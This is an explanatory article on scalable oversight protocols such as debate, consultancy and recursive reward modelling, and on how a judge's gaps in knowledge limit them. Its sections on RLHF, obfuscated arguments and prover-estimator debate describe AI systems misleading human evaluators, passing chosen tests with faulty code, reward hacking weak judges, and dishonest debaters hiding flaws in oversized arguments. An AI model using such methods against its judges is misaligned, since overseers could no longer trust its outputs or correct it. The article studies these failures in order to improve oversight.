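# How a judge's background knowledge limits debate and other scalable oversight protocols

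## What the judge is asked to do, and the kinds of knowledge it can lack

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems when the supervisor could not do the work, and perhaps could not check it, alone. Its best-known methods use a judge, which is a person or a weaker AI model that reads what an AI system has written and gives a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to measure or train the system. The judge usually knows less about the subject than the system does, and how much anyone learns from an explanation depends on what they already know. Education researchers have studied this effect in students for decades. A judge is in a harder position than a student because the explanation may be wrong and its writer may gain from being believed.

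### Why the supervisor may know less

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by what a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph. Nobody can demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but anyone can recognise when they are done well. A third kind has answers whose flaws are too subtle for a person to notice without help. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a long AI-written report on public policy or a scientific experiment. A reader who does not follow the science cannot tell whether a revision has improved the report.

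An extreme case came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the organisation behind Lean and a partner confirmed it the next day. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that people can barely read the proof. Alpöge estimated that a written-out version would run to 60,000 pages.

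A machine could do the checking there. No such checker exists for a policy report or a treatment plan, and oversight of that kind of work still "bottoms out in human judgement" (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*). Developers can also use a weaker model as the judge instead of a person. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reasoning that a company may well use its previous generation of models to supervise the next.

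### Debate

Irving and his co-authors describe debate as a game between two AI agents. Both receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the question, answers and statements, and names the winner. Training pushes each agent to maximise its chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first agent points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to see why passports matter once an agent has mentioned them, and does not have to think of them unprompted. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than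 refuting a lie, for which the paper offers an analogy from complexity theory.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested debate with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters had read a short story that the judge had not. The judge first gave a probability for each of two answers to a question about the story. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and then the judge and debaters took turns. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verified quotations from the story. After each round, the judge gave new probabilities and chose whether to continue.

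The judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. With this scoring, judges do best on average when they report their honest beliefs. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave that debater's answer. If the judge finished at 80% for the correct answer, the honest debater scored about −0.32 and the dishonest one about −2.32.

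Debate can start from a single answer rather than two fixed ones. In the version that Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, one model writes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides only whether the solution is correct.

### Consultancy

Consultancy, which Michael and his co-authors introduced as a baseline, is like debate but without the opponent. A coin toss decides whether the one consultant argues for the correct or the incorrect answer. The judge and consultant then take turns until the judge ends the session and gives a probability for each answer. The consultant's length limits are twice a debater's, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate.

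The coin toss imitates a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the first model learns to sound truthful whether or not its outputs are true. Assigning the wrong answer half the time makes this danger explicit and means that a judge who always defers is right only half the time.

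In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, built this condition from their assigned sessions by keeping those in which the consultant defended the answer the same model gave when asked directly. Open consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use more closely than assigned consultancy does. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is already in a consultancy.

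### Recursive reward modelling

Jan Leike and colleagues proposed a different kind of help in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018). A person first trains an assistant, A₁, on a task the person can evaluate alone. A₁ then helps the person evaluate the work of a more capable agent, A₂, to train it. A₂ can then help with A₃, and so on. At each stage, the judge sees the work and whatever the assistant has prepared, such as a summary, a check of one component, or some background. The judge then gives an evaluation, which is used to train the next reward model.

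If the work is a fantasy novel, reading whole drafts would take the judge far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. If it is a research paper, an assistant checks whether the experiments were sound and whether the text reports them accurately. The judge does less of the work at each successive stage.

The scheme needs a complete division of labour, since the next agent may push any unevaluated aspect in an unwanted direction. Leike and his co-authors also left open whether an assistant's small mistakes turn into larger ones in the agent it helps to train. A gap in the judge's knowledge can matter both when the judge trains the assistant and when the judge relies on it. Dividing a task also doesn't always make the pieces easy to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that current protocols assume one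 person can judge every subtask correctly, while experts may still disagree on some subtasks, such as deciding how much an experiment bears on whether an AI system is scheming. The paper still considers decomposition useful as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

### When verdicts become rewards

A mistaken verdict in an evaluation spoils one measurement, but in training the system changes in response to it. If the judge rejects a correct answer, the system misses a reward it had earned, whereas accepting a wrong answer makes the reasoning behind it more common, and the same judge will probably accept that reasoning again in the next batch. Elasky and his co-authors give this difference as the reason they care most about wrong acceptances.

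*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how RLHF affects people's judgments of a model's answers. Readers saw a passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's answer and argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, readers accepted 41.0% of the earlier version's answers and 65.1% of the later version's. The share of questions the model answered correctly barely changed, but the model got better at selecting or inventing supporting evidence. In a separate programming task, it learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators chose to run.

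Kenton, Janzer and their co-authors saw the same drift when a weaker AI model judged solutions to mathematics problems. As training went on, the judge gave higher rewards while the share of correct answers fell and its verdicts became less accurate. Adding a critic greatly delayed the decline, but only when the critic had a word limit. Without one, the critic won nearly every exchange by writing at length.

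### Three ways of not knowing

An **information gap** exists when the judge lacks facts or a text that the debaters have, but could use them if shown. For example, a patient may not know whether a blood test came back normal, but the doctor can settle the question by reading out one line of the file. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues had this kind of gap. The stories were invented, so general knowledge was of almost no help, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%.

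A **skill gap** exists when the judge can see the material but lacks the concepts or practice needed to follow it. A patient can look at the same heartbeat trace as her cardiologist and still be unable to tell whether the rhythm is dangerous. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues separated skill gaps from missing information by using two kinds of tasks. In one, the judge could not see an article that the debaters could read. In the other, which covered mathematics, logic and science, judge and debaters saw the same question and differed only in ability.

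A skill gap is easy to underestimate because someone who lacks a skill can still make correct statements about the subject. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay on university mathematics, describes a student who can recite the formal definition of a limit but cannot use it, and who may therefore struggle to validate an AI-generated argument that relies on it. According to the essay, telling a valid proof step from a merely plausible one takes essentially the same competence as writing the proof. Psychologists describe part of what the student lacks as schemas, organised pieces of long-term knowledge that let an expert treat many details as one unit.

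A **misconception** is a false belief about the subject that the judge holds before the protocol starts. A patient who is sure that antibiotics cure colds, for example, will distrust a doctor who refuses to prescribe them and feel reassured by one who agrees. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around such beliefs. Each of its ten scientific and technological topics has a true and a false general view, and each view is paired with more specific claims that it makes more likely. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will readily accept the false claim that American policy on them in the 1970s concerned exploratory research, and will find the true claim, that the policy constrained an existing market, odd.

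A judge who only lacks information starts near even odds, but a judge with a misconception starts out favoring the wrong answer, sometimes confidently, and a dishonest debater only has to agree with it. Showing the judge a document with the missing information closes an information gap but may not help with either of the other two kinds of gap.

Real judges can have all three limits at once, as well as others. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell list bias and limited mental capacity alongside missing domain knowledge. The readers Wen and colleagues recruited could read well and had the passage, but they were short of time. Irving and Askell suspected that debate amplifies what the judge brings to it, so it would work above some threshold of ability and fail below it. They offered this as an intuition and called for experiments.

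### Understanding, agreement and discrimination

A judge **understands** an explanation when the judge can say which step depends on which, apply the explanation to a new case, and notice what would change if a premise were false. A judge **agrees** with an explanation when the judge concludes that it is right. Either can occur without the other. A historian of astronomy understands Ptolemy's Earth-centred system but rejects it. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes results verified in Lean but regards this as basically an appeal to authority until he has studied them himself.

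**Discrimination** is how much more often a judge accepts correct explanations than wrong ones. Measuring it requires many verdicts, on both correct and wrong explanations, and an answer key that the judge has not seen. Friedman could score very well by trusting Lean, without understanding any of the proofs. A reader who follows every step of an argument but misses its false premise scores badly.

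Psychologists commonly measure discrimination with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(rate of accepting correct explanations) − z(rate of accepting wrong ones)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0; about 84% lies below 1, so z(0.84) is about 1. The subtraction comes from a simple model in which the judge finds each explanation more or less plausible and accepts everything above some threshold c. Plausibility follows a bell curve with mean m₁ for correct explanations and an equally wide one with mean m₀ for wrong explanations, measured in units of their common standard deviation. Then z of the acceptance rate is m₁ − c for correct explanations and m₀ − c for wrong ones. Subtracting cancels c and leaves m₁ − m₀, the distance between the curves, so d′ stays the same if the judge becomes more lenient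 and accepts more of both.

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge reads equal numbers of correct and wrong explanations, first in technical wording and then in simpler wording.

| | Technical wording | Simpler wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correct explanations accepted | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong explanations accepted | 50% | 70% |
| All explanations accepted | 60% | 77.5% |
| d′ | 0.52 | 0.51 |
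| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 57.5% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct explanations the judge accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. With the simpler wording, the judge's agreement rose by 17.5 points, but its verdicts became a worse training signal. It used to accept correct explanations 20 points more often than wrong ones, and now the difference is 15. The simpler wording would look like a success if we measured only how many correct explanations the judge accepts.

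Something similar happened to real raters in the study by Shi and colleagues. Some answered alone, while others first saw three candidate answers from an AI model with short reasons. When the model's answer was right, the assisted groups were 7.3 points more accurate than the unassisted raters. When it was wrong, accuracy was 20.6% with assistance and 36.7% without. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7% with assistance and 62.5% without, so the overall figures don't reveal these differences. Shi and colleagues present this as an observational comparison, so it does not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

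Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones when the adviser is usually right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that in open consultancy the consultant was equally convincing whether it had chosen the correct answer or not. On the tasks that involved neither a hidden text nor images, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A hypothetical judge who accepted 95% of its correct choices and 95% of its incorrect ones would reach about 81% accuracy with a d′ of zero.

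For this reason some researchers avoid plain accuracy. Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, which weights performance on correct and wrong answers equally, because a judge who defaults to one verdict can still score well on accuracy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is zero when verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Converting either figure to d′ also requires the two acceptance rates.

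## The view that a judge can check arguments it could not produce

Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors from the product takes longer. Debate and recursive reward modelling both assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it. The AI systems are meant to do the searching and leave the judge a question small enough to answer, so that a judge who knows far less than the debaters can still tell correct answers from wrong ones.

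*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the view that a judge can check arguments it could not produce with a debate about a large change to a program. One AI system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes a line that calls a library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without having read the program.

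In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman describes the general hope that whenever people rely on an AI system's answer, the process will end with a human fully understanding why that answer is correct.

### Halving an argument

Suppose one debater, the claimant, says that a 1,024-step calculation ends in a certain result. The other, the challenger, says the result is wrong. The judge has time to check one step.

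The claimant gives the intermediate result after step 512. If that result is wrong, the first half contains a mistake; otherwise, the mistake must be in the second half. The challenger names the half it disputes, the claimant gives the result at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this process. The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,024 steps to 512, then 256, and after ten rounds to a single step, which the judge checks.

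If the claimant's result is wrong, a challenger who can recognise wrong midpoints always keeps a mistake inside the disputed stretch. If the result and all the midpoints are right, the challenger ends up disputing a correct step and loses. A calculation of a million steps takes twenty rounds, and the judge checks only one step.

Irving and colleagues apply this procedure to counting the primes below a very large number. The claimant gives a total for the whole range and for its lower half, the challenger picks the half with the false count, and they repeat this until a single number remains. The judge has to add and subtract, and check whether that number is prime.

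Their general result comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory that a computer needs to solve them. A polynomial-time procedure is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. In the theoretical model the judge is a procedure of this kind, H. Working alone, H can answer only the questions in the class P. If an agent proposes a solution and H checks it, the pair can answer the questions in NP, a class that probably contains much harder problems. An opponent who replies to the proposal extends the range again, and so does each further turn. A whole debate about a question q corresponds to the formula

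∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Here ∃ means "there is" and marks the claimant's statements, while ∀ means "for every" and marks the challenger's. The formula is true if the claimant has an opening statement such that, whatever the challenger replies, the claimant has an answer, and so on until H accepts.

By a standard theorem, every problem in the class PSPACE can be written as a debate in which the number of turns grows polynomially with the size of the problem. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. A polynomial-time judge therefore gives the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. The full reason for the verdict is the tree of all possible debates, which may be exponentially large, but the judge sees only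 one path through it.

Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and do not expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. It leads them to hope that the debaters' ability and developers' ability to train them, rather than the judge, will limit what debate can do.

### Evaluating and doing

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al.) bases its theoretical case for recursive reward modelling on the assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. Evaluation can take less labour or fewer insights. Peer reviewers routinely assess research they could not have done. A person can quickly confirm that a proposed tour of a road network visits every town exactly once, though finding one can take exponential time with known methods.

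If the assumption holds at every stage, each assistant can make the next agent's work easy enough for a person to evaluate. Leike and his co-authors compare this to a company in which each manager only has to assess their direct reports, with help from other teams. They argue that if mistakes stay bounded from one stage to the next, one could show that the whole hierarchy is aligned by using induction, the method mathematicians use to prove a statement for all whole numbers.

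They also say that the assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, because evaluating the answer "yes" is as hard as answering the question. They think it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Most experiments on debate and consultancy use questions with two possible answers, so in those experiments the assumption depends entirely on the judge's ability to evaluate explanations. The essay *Ascertaining Learning* denies that evaluating explanations is easier than producing them in mathematics.

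Leike and his co-authors find support for this view in the common belief that P and NP are different classes, which would mean that some solutions are easy to check but hard to find. Whether the classes differ is still an open question, but the known gap between finding and checking has narrowed. Aaronson (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that the hardest cases take time exponential in n. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) time, which is less than exponential but still more than any polynomial. Checking a proposed assignment takes one pass through the list.

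These comparisons measure computing time, but extra time to read an explanation may not help a person who is unfamiliar with its concepts.

### What the judge must already understand

The PSPACE theorem states that someone can choose a suitable judge for each problem, so a theorist can look at the problem first and then write a judge, H, that handles the last step. Developers who recruit human judges have to work with the knowledge those people already have. The theorem applies to these judges only if they understand the terms of the final claim and answer it correctly.

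The dispute about the library version meets both conditions. The judge lacked information that one look at the server supplied. This example doesn't show what happens when the last claim contains a concept that takes months to learn.

Irving and colleagues discuss a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that is new to the judge. The debaters narrow their dispute to one inference in category theory, which says that the free functor from sets to groups is unique because it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and forgetful functors and left adjoints are both unique. A judge who has never heard of functors can check this inference by replacing the terms with letters, since its validity doesn't depend on what they mean. If F is the L of U, there is only one U, and each U has only one L, then there is only one F.

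This works because the concept enters the argument through explicit rules and both debaters accept the premises. Irving and colleagues expect the example to leave readers uneasy, and they ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that merely looks logical. They also point out that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways that nobody can formalise. For example, a radiologist draws on years of practice when calling a shadow on a scan suspicious. If the debaters narrow their dispute to whether the shadow is suspicious, a judge without that experience still can't decide who is right.

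A judge can also understand the last claim in a debate and still misjudge it. If the claimant opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the challenger's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept but the judge rejects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) adds that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how people interpret it. A judge may therefore verify a true statement and still draw the conclusion that a debater wanted.

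### Arguments too large to search

Halving also requires the challenger to know which half contains the mistake. In 2020, researchers who tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics problems found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this by building an argument so large that nobody could locate its fatal error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*.

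In the 1,024-step example, suppose exactly one step is wrong. The challenger can prove in another way that the conclusion is false, but it cannot locate the wrong step. It therefore has to guess which half contains the error in each round, and the chance of guessing right ten times is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In the other 1,023 cases, the judge examines a correct step and rightly approves it, and the wrong answer wins.

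Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has published. An honest debater can show that factors exist by running a primality test. A dishonest one picks a number X and asserts that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these assertions must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without information about the factors that no known method can supply in a reasonable time. They do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest and dishonest arguments look so different, but they could not find a reliable difference between the two in the physics debates.

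In their method for building such an argument, the debater starts with an answer to defend. It picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

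Honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Two honest argument trees from the experiments had about 20 to 30 claims each, though much of each tree remained unexplored. The debaters' probabilities differed little at the ends of the branches, at most about 100% against 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, a requirement that Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

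The judge's lack of knowledge partly explains this length. An expert may reach a conclusion in a few steps by using concepts that summarize a great deal of experience. To explain the conclusion to a layperson, the expert has to break each concept into simpler claims. But the expert may trust a concept because it has worked many times, without having an argument for it from simpler principles. Barnes and Christiano therefore think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify.

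### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making the claimant write everything down. In the simplest version, the claimant produces the complete argument, step by step, in a form that people could check if they had enough time. The challenger reads it all and points to one faulty step, and the judge decides only that step. Because every step is small and visible, the work an honest challenger needs to find a fault is not much greater than the length of the argument. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is, so raters would look at a fixed number of sentences for a contract of any length.

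Human judgements vary, so the paper also treats them as random. In its example, a claimant reviewing studies of caffeine and learning excludes one for a methodological flaw and predicts that three quarters of raters will agree that the flaw exists. If the challenger disputes this prediction, raters judge whether the study has the flaw. The claimant wins if the share who say it does is close enough to three quarters.

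In this version, a constant K measures how sensitive the final result is to small shifts in the raters' probabilities. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even when K is 1, though, the published protocol draws millions of judgements on the disputed step.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing everything down gives up the main advantage of halving, that nobody had to spell out the whole argument. The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues keeps the step-by-step narrowing but changes what the challenger has to know. One debater, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities and does not have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. If the prover has the direction right, it is rewarded in proportion to the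 size of the error, and if not, it is penalised. The debate continues within the chosen subclaim until human judgement settles the last one.

Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator rejects the conclusion and gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true. Say the prover picks one at random and bets that 75% is too low. It gains 0.25 if the subclaim is true, which has a probability of three quarters, and loses 0.75 if it is false:

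¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0

On average the prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw, because the estimator's uncertainty matches its own.

An honest prover needs protection, since an estimator could attack any argument by casting a little doubt on every part. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, critics would have to discredit a quarter of the favourable studies. If they pick that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being discredited but the conclusion is certain to change, so ε is 1/4 and ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead depends on all of 1,024 steps, one randomly chosen failure overturns it, so ε is 1/1,024 and ρ is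 1,024.

If the prover can offer only fragile arguments, the protocol rejects them, even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones. They also think people should distrust any conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgements.

The proof is a limited guide to training. It shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but the construction uses the true answers, so nobody can run it. The computing power required also rises steeply with the number of subclaims per round, since the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the earlier definition of stability.

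### Whose limits these protocols address

Both protocols reduce the work honest debaters must do, but neither gives the judge any knowledge. Their proofs represent human judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that such formal analyses treat human judgements as correct by definition.

In the caffeine example, suppose the excluded study is sound, but three quarters of raters misunderstand its statistics and would call it flawed. The claimant who predicts that 75% will call it flawed wins, and pointing out that the study is sound earns no reward. The estimator in the other protocol has the same incentive in the last round, where its reward depends on the judge's answer.

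The protocols can help when a skill gap only makes the argument longer, which happens if the missing concept breaks down into steps that the judge already understands. Doubly-efficient debate handles the extra length well, since the debaters read the added steps and the judge still decides just one. Prover-estimator debate can help too, if the longer argument is stable. But nobody can break down a concept such as "suspicious shadow" in this way, so it stays whole until the last round, when the judge has to decide a claim that requires the missing skill.

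### Judges who make slips

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that real judges make mistakes, but they left open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions. Later work distinguishes occasional mistakes from those a judge makes every time.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* models a person who questions a single AI system and may carry out a check incorrectly. The probability c of carrying it out correctly has the form

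c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

Here e is the effort spent, ξ is the person's expertise and access to tools, and ℓ is the load, meaning how much the person must read and keep in mind. The functions f and r do not decrease as expertise rises, so an expert can carry a heavier load at the same reliability. The paper offers the formula as an illustration and does not fit it to human data.

They use it to compare two ways of checking that a table of numbers C is the product of two others, A and B. A person can multiply A and B in full, which is exact but laborious. Or they can pick a random list of numbers x and compare A(Bx) with Cx, which is much easier and exposes a wrong C at least half the time. Under the assumed loads, a wrong product has up to a 6.2% chance of passing full multiplication. Five random checks lower that bound to 3.3%, while a correct product still passes at least 91.1% of the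 time. Small checks help here because each one is easy and has a known chance of catching an error. That chance is rarely known for questions about policy or medicine.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, also do without an opponent. They consider computations whose output stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers change, so spot checks are enough. They suggest making a task robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This removes occasional mistakes, but if most of the people share a misconception, the majority answer will still be wrong.

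### Judges who are wrong about a subject

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one based on debate, combining theoretical results with experiments. In a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Geoffrey Irving describes systematic human error as a weak point of that sketch and proposes a partial remedy.

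His model assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. If H(x) is the human answer to question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

Pr(H(x) is wrong) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ

The remedy lets the challenger choose a set of questions, at most a fraction ε of the total, and replace the judge's answers to them with its own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the claimant can then win only with an argument that holds up when any fraction of the answers up to ε is wrong. To keep the challenger from changing the set during the debate, Irving suggests having a frozen copy of the challenger decide which questions to overrule, and sampling questions at random to check that the copy doesn't overrule too many. He is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

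In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set ε, since many important questions have no answer key to check people's answers against. One reply was that teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers, which helps estimate ε if μ is known. Another was to raise ε until the protocol stops making progress on a useful task, then lower it slightly. That method finds the largest error rate the protocol can tolerate while remaining useful, but people's actual error rate could be higher.

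The choice of μ is a bigger problem. It could describe the questions that people normally meet, or the ones that trained debaters steer them towards. Irving notes that these may be very different, and that the debaters' questions could fall mostly within the small fraction that people get wrong. This can happen when a judge's errors cluster in one subject. For example, two hypothetical judges each answer 99% of ordinary questions correctly. One makes errors scattered across subjects. The other is right about everything except immunology, which accounts for 1% of ordinary questions. If both judge a debate that depends on ten immunology questions, the first will probably answer all ten correctly, while the second will get all ten wrong.

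| | Scattered errors | All errors in immunology |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on ordinary questions | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong on immunology questions | 1% | 100% |
| Chance that all ten answers are right | 90% | 0% |

With ε at 1%, Irving's rule would let the challenger overrule every immunology answer. That would block false claims about immunology, but also every true claim that depends on those answers. A comment under the post gives a similar argument, using an analogy from computing. If the question is whether a particular program halts, and μ covers all programs, the answers relevant to that program are such a tiny fraction of the total that the challenger can overrule them all.

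Errors from a skill gap or misconception are likely to cluster, since a judge who lacks a concept may misjudge every question that depends on it. Developers can observe the debaters' questions directly, so they could measure the judge's errors on those questions and avoid a mismatch between the test and the debate. They would still need someone who knows the right answers.

### Proofs that a machine can check

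Formal proofs are the most favourable case for this view. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Lance Fortnow discussed in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (Computational Complexity blog, 2026), came with a proof in Lean, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis is also in Lean. A judge can accept the result of such a proof without reading it, however long it is.

The judge still has to understand the formal statement. For 3-SAT, a beginner can fairly quickly learn what the puzzle is and what it means for an algorithm to take a certain time. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function of complex numbers, and a beginner may need months of mathematics to understand it. Even someone who knows the subject must check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. If the definition of running time counted any look-up in a table as one step, however long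 the table took to build, Lean could certify an algorithm for 3-SAT as fast even though it would be useless in practice.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also formalised their 2023 theorem on debate with random human judgements in Lean. The formal proof confirms that the protocol works if the raters behave like the oracle in the theorem, but whether people behave that way cannot be checked in Lean.

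The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate suggests requiring debaters to supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where one bad step invalidates the result, and having them argue about the less exact ones. In a debate over a vaccine trial, a computer could then verify the statistical derivation, but the judge would still have to decide whether the trial participants were similar enough to the patients who would receive the vaccine.

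## The view that prior knowledge limits which explanations a judge can evaluate

Protocols that narrow a dispute leave the judge one small step to check. But a step that a specialist understands at a glance can involve many unfamiliar ideas for someone else. Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s, explains why. The theory concerns students, not people who supervise AI systems, but applied to judges it implies that they will be unable to follow some explanations, however clear and honest, until they learn more about the subject.

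### Working memory and schemas

Working memory holds whatever a person is thinking about. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, describes it as severely limited when the material is new. George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven items, and Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that it holds about four. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and each schema stored there takes up only one place in working memory, however much detail it contains. An expert can therefore think about far more at once than a novice whose working memory is just as large.

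Strong chess players remember a position from a real game much better than beginners do. If an experimenter shuffles the pieces, most of that advantage disappears, though a little remains, probably because some familiar patterns turn up by chance.

People also use schemas to decide where to look and what to do next, which Kalyuga calls the executive role of schemas. Someone without the relevant schemas has to search more or less at random or follow outside guidance. For learners who know very little, he writes, outside guidance may be the only source of direction. A judge gets that guidance from the debaters or the consultant.

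### Three chunks or nine parts

Suppose a region starts screening for a cancer, and the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis rises from 60% to 85%. A debater argues that the screening has probably saved few lives, if any. An epidemiologist can follow this argument as three familiar ideas, while a novice has to work through nine separate parts.

| The epidemiologist's three chunks | The novice's nine parts |
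|---|---|
| Lead-time bias | (1) The five years start at diagnosis. (2) Screening brings diagnosis forward. (3) A patient who dies on the same date as before may now pass the five-year mark. |
| Overdiagnosis | (4) Some tumours would never cause harm. (5) Screening finds these too. (6) People who have them survive, which raises the survival rate. |
| Flat mortality | (7) The death rate covers everyone in the region, diagnosed or not. (8) Earlier and extra diagnoses lower it only if they prevent deaths. (9) It has not changed. |

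The other debater replies that patients now live longer after their diagnosis, and that living longer is what it means to save a life. The epidemiologist immediately recognises this as lead-time bias. A patient who would have been diagnosed at 70 and died at 73 is now diagnosed at 66 and still dies at 73. She now counts as a five-year survivor, though she lives no longer than before. To see this, the novice has to remember that the five years start at diagnosis, that screening has made the diagnosis earlier, and that the date of death has not changed, all while reading a reply that sounds reasonable.

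Psychologists call the number of parts that a person must hold in mind together **element interactivity**. A list of nine foreign words has low interactivity because a student can learn each word separately. The screening argument has high interactivity because, for example, part 8 makes sense only to someone who has parts 2, 5 and 7 in mind. Kalyuga stresses that interactivity depends on the learner, since what a person already knows determines what counts as one element. It therefore can't be measured by the length of a transcript or the number of steps in an argument.

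This is a problem for protocols that narrow a dispute to one claim. A judge could check each of the nine parts, find them all true, and still not see that together they defeat the claim about saved lives. The debaters could instead make the final question about how the parts combine, but then the judge would need to consider all nine again.

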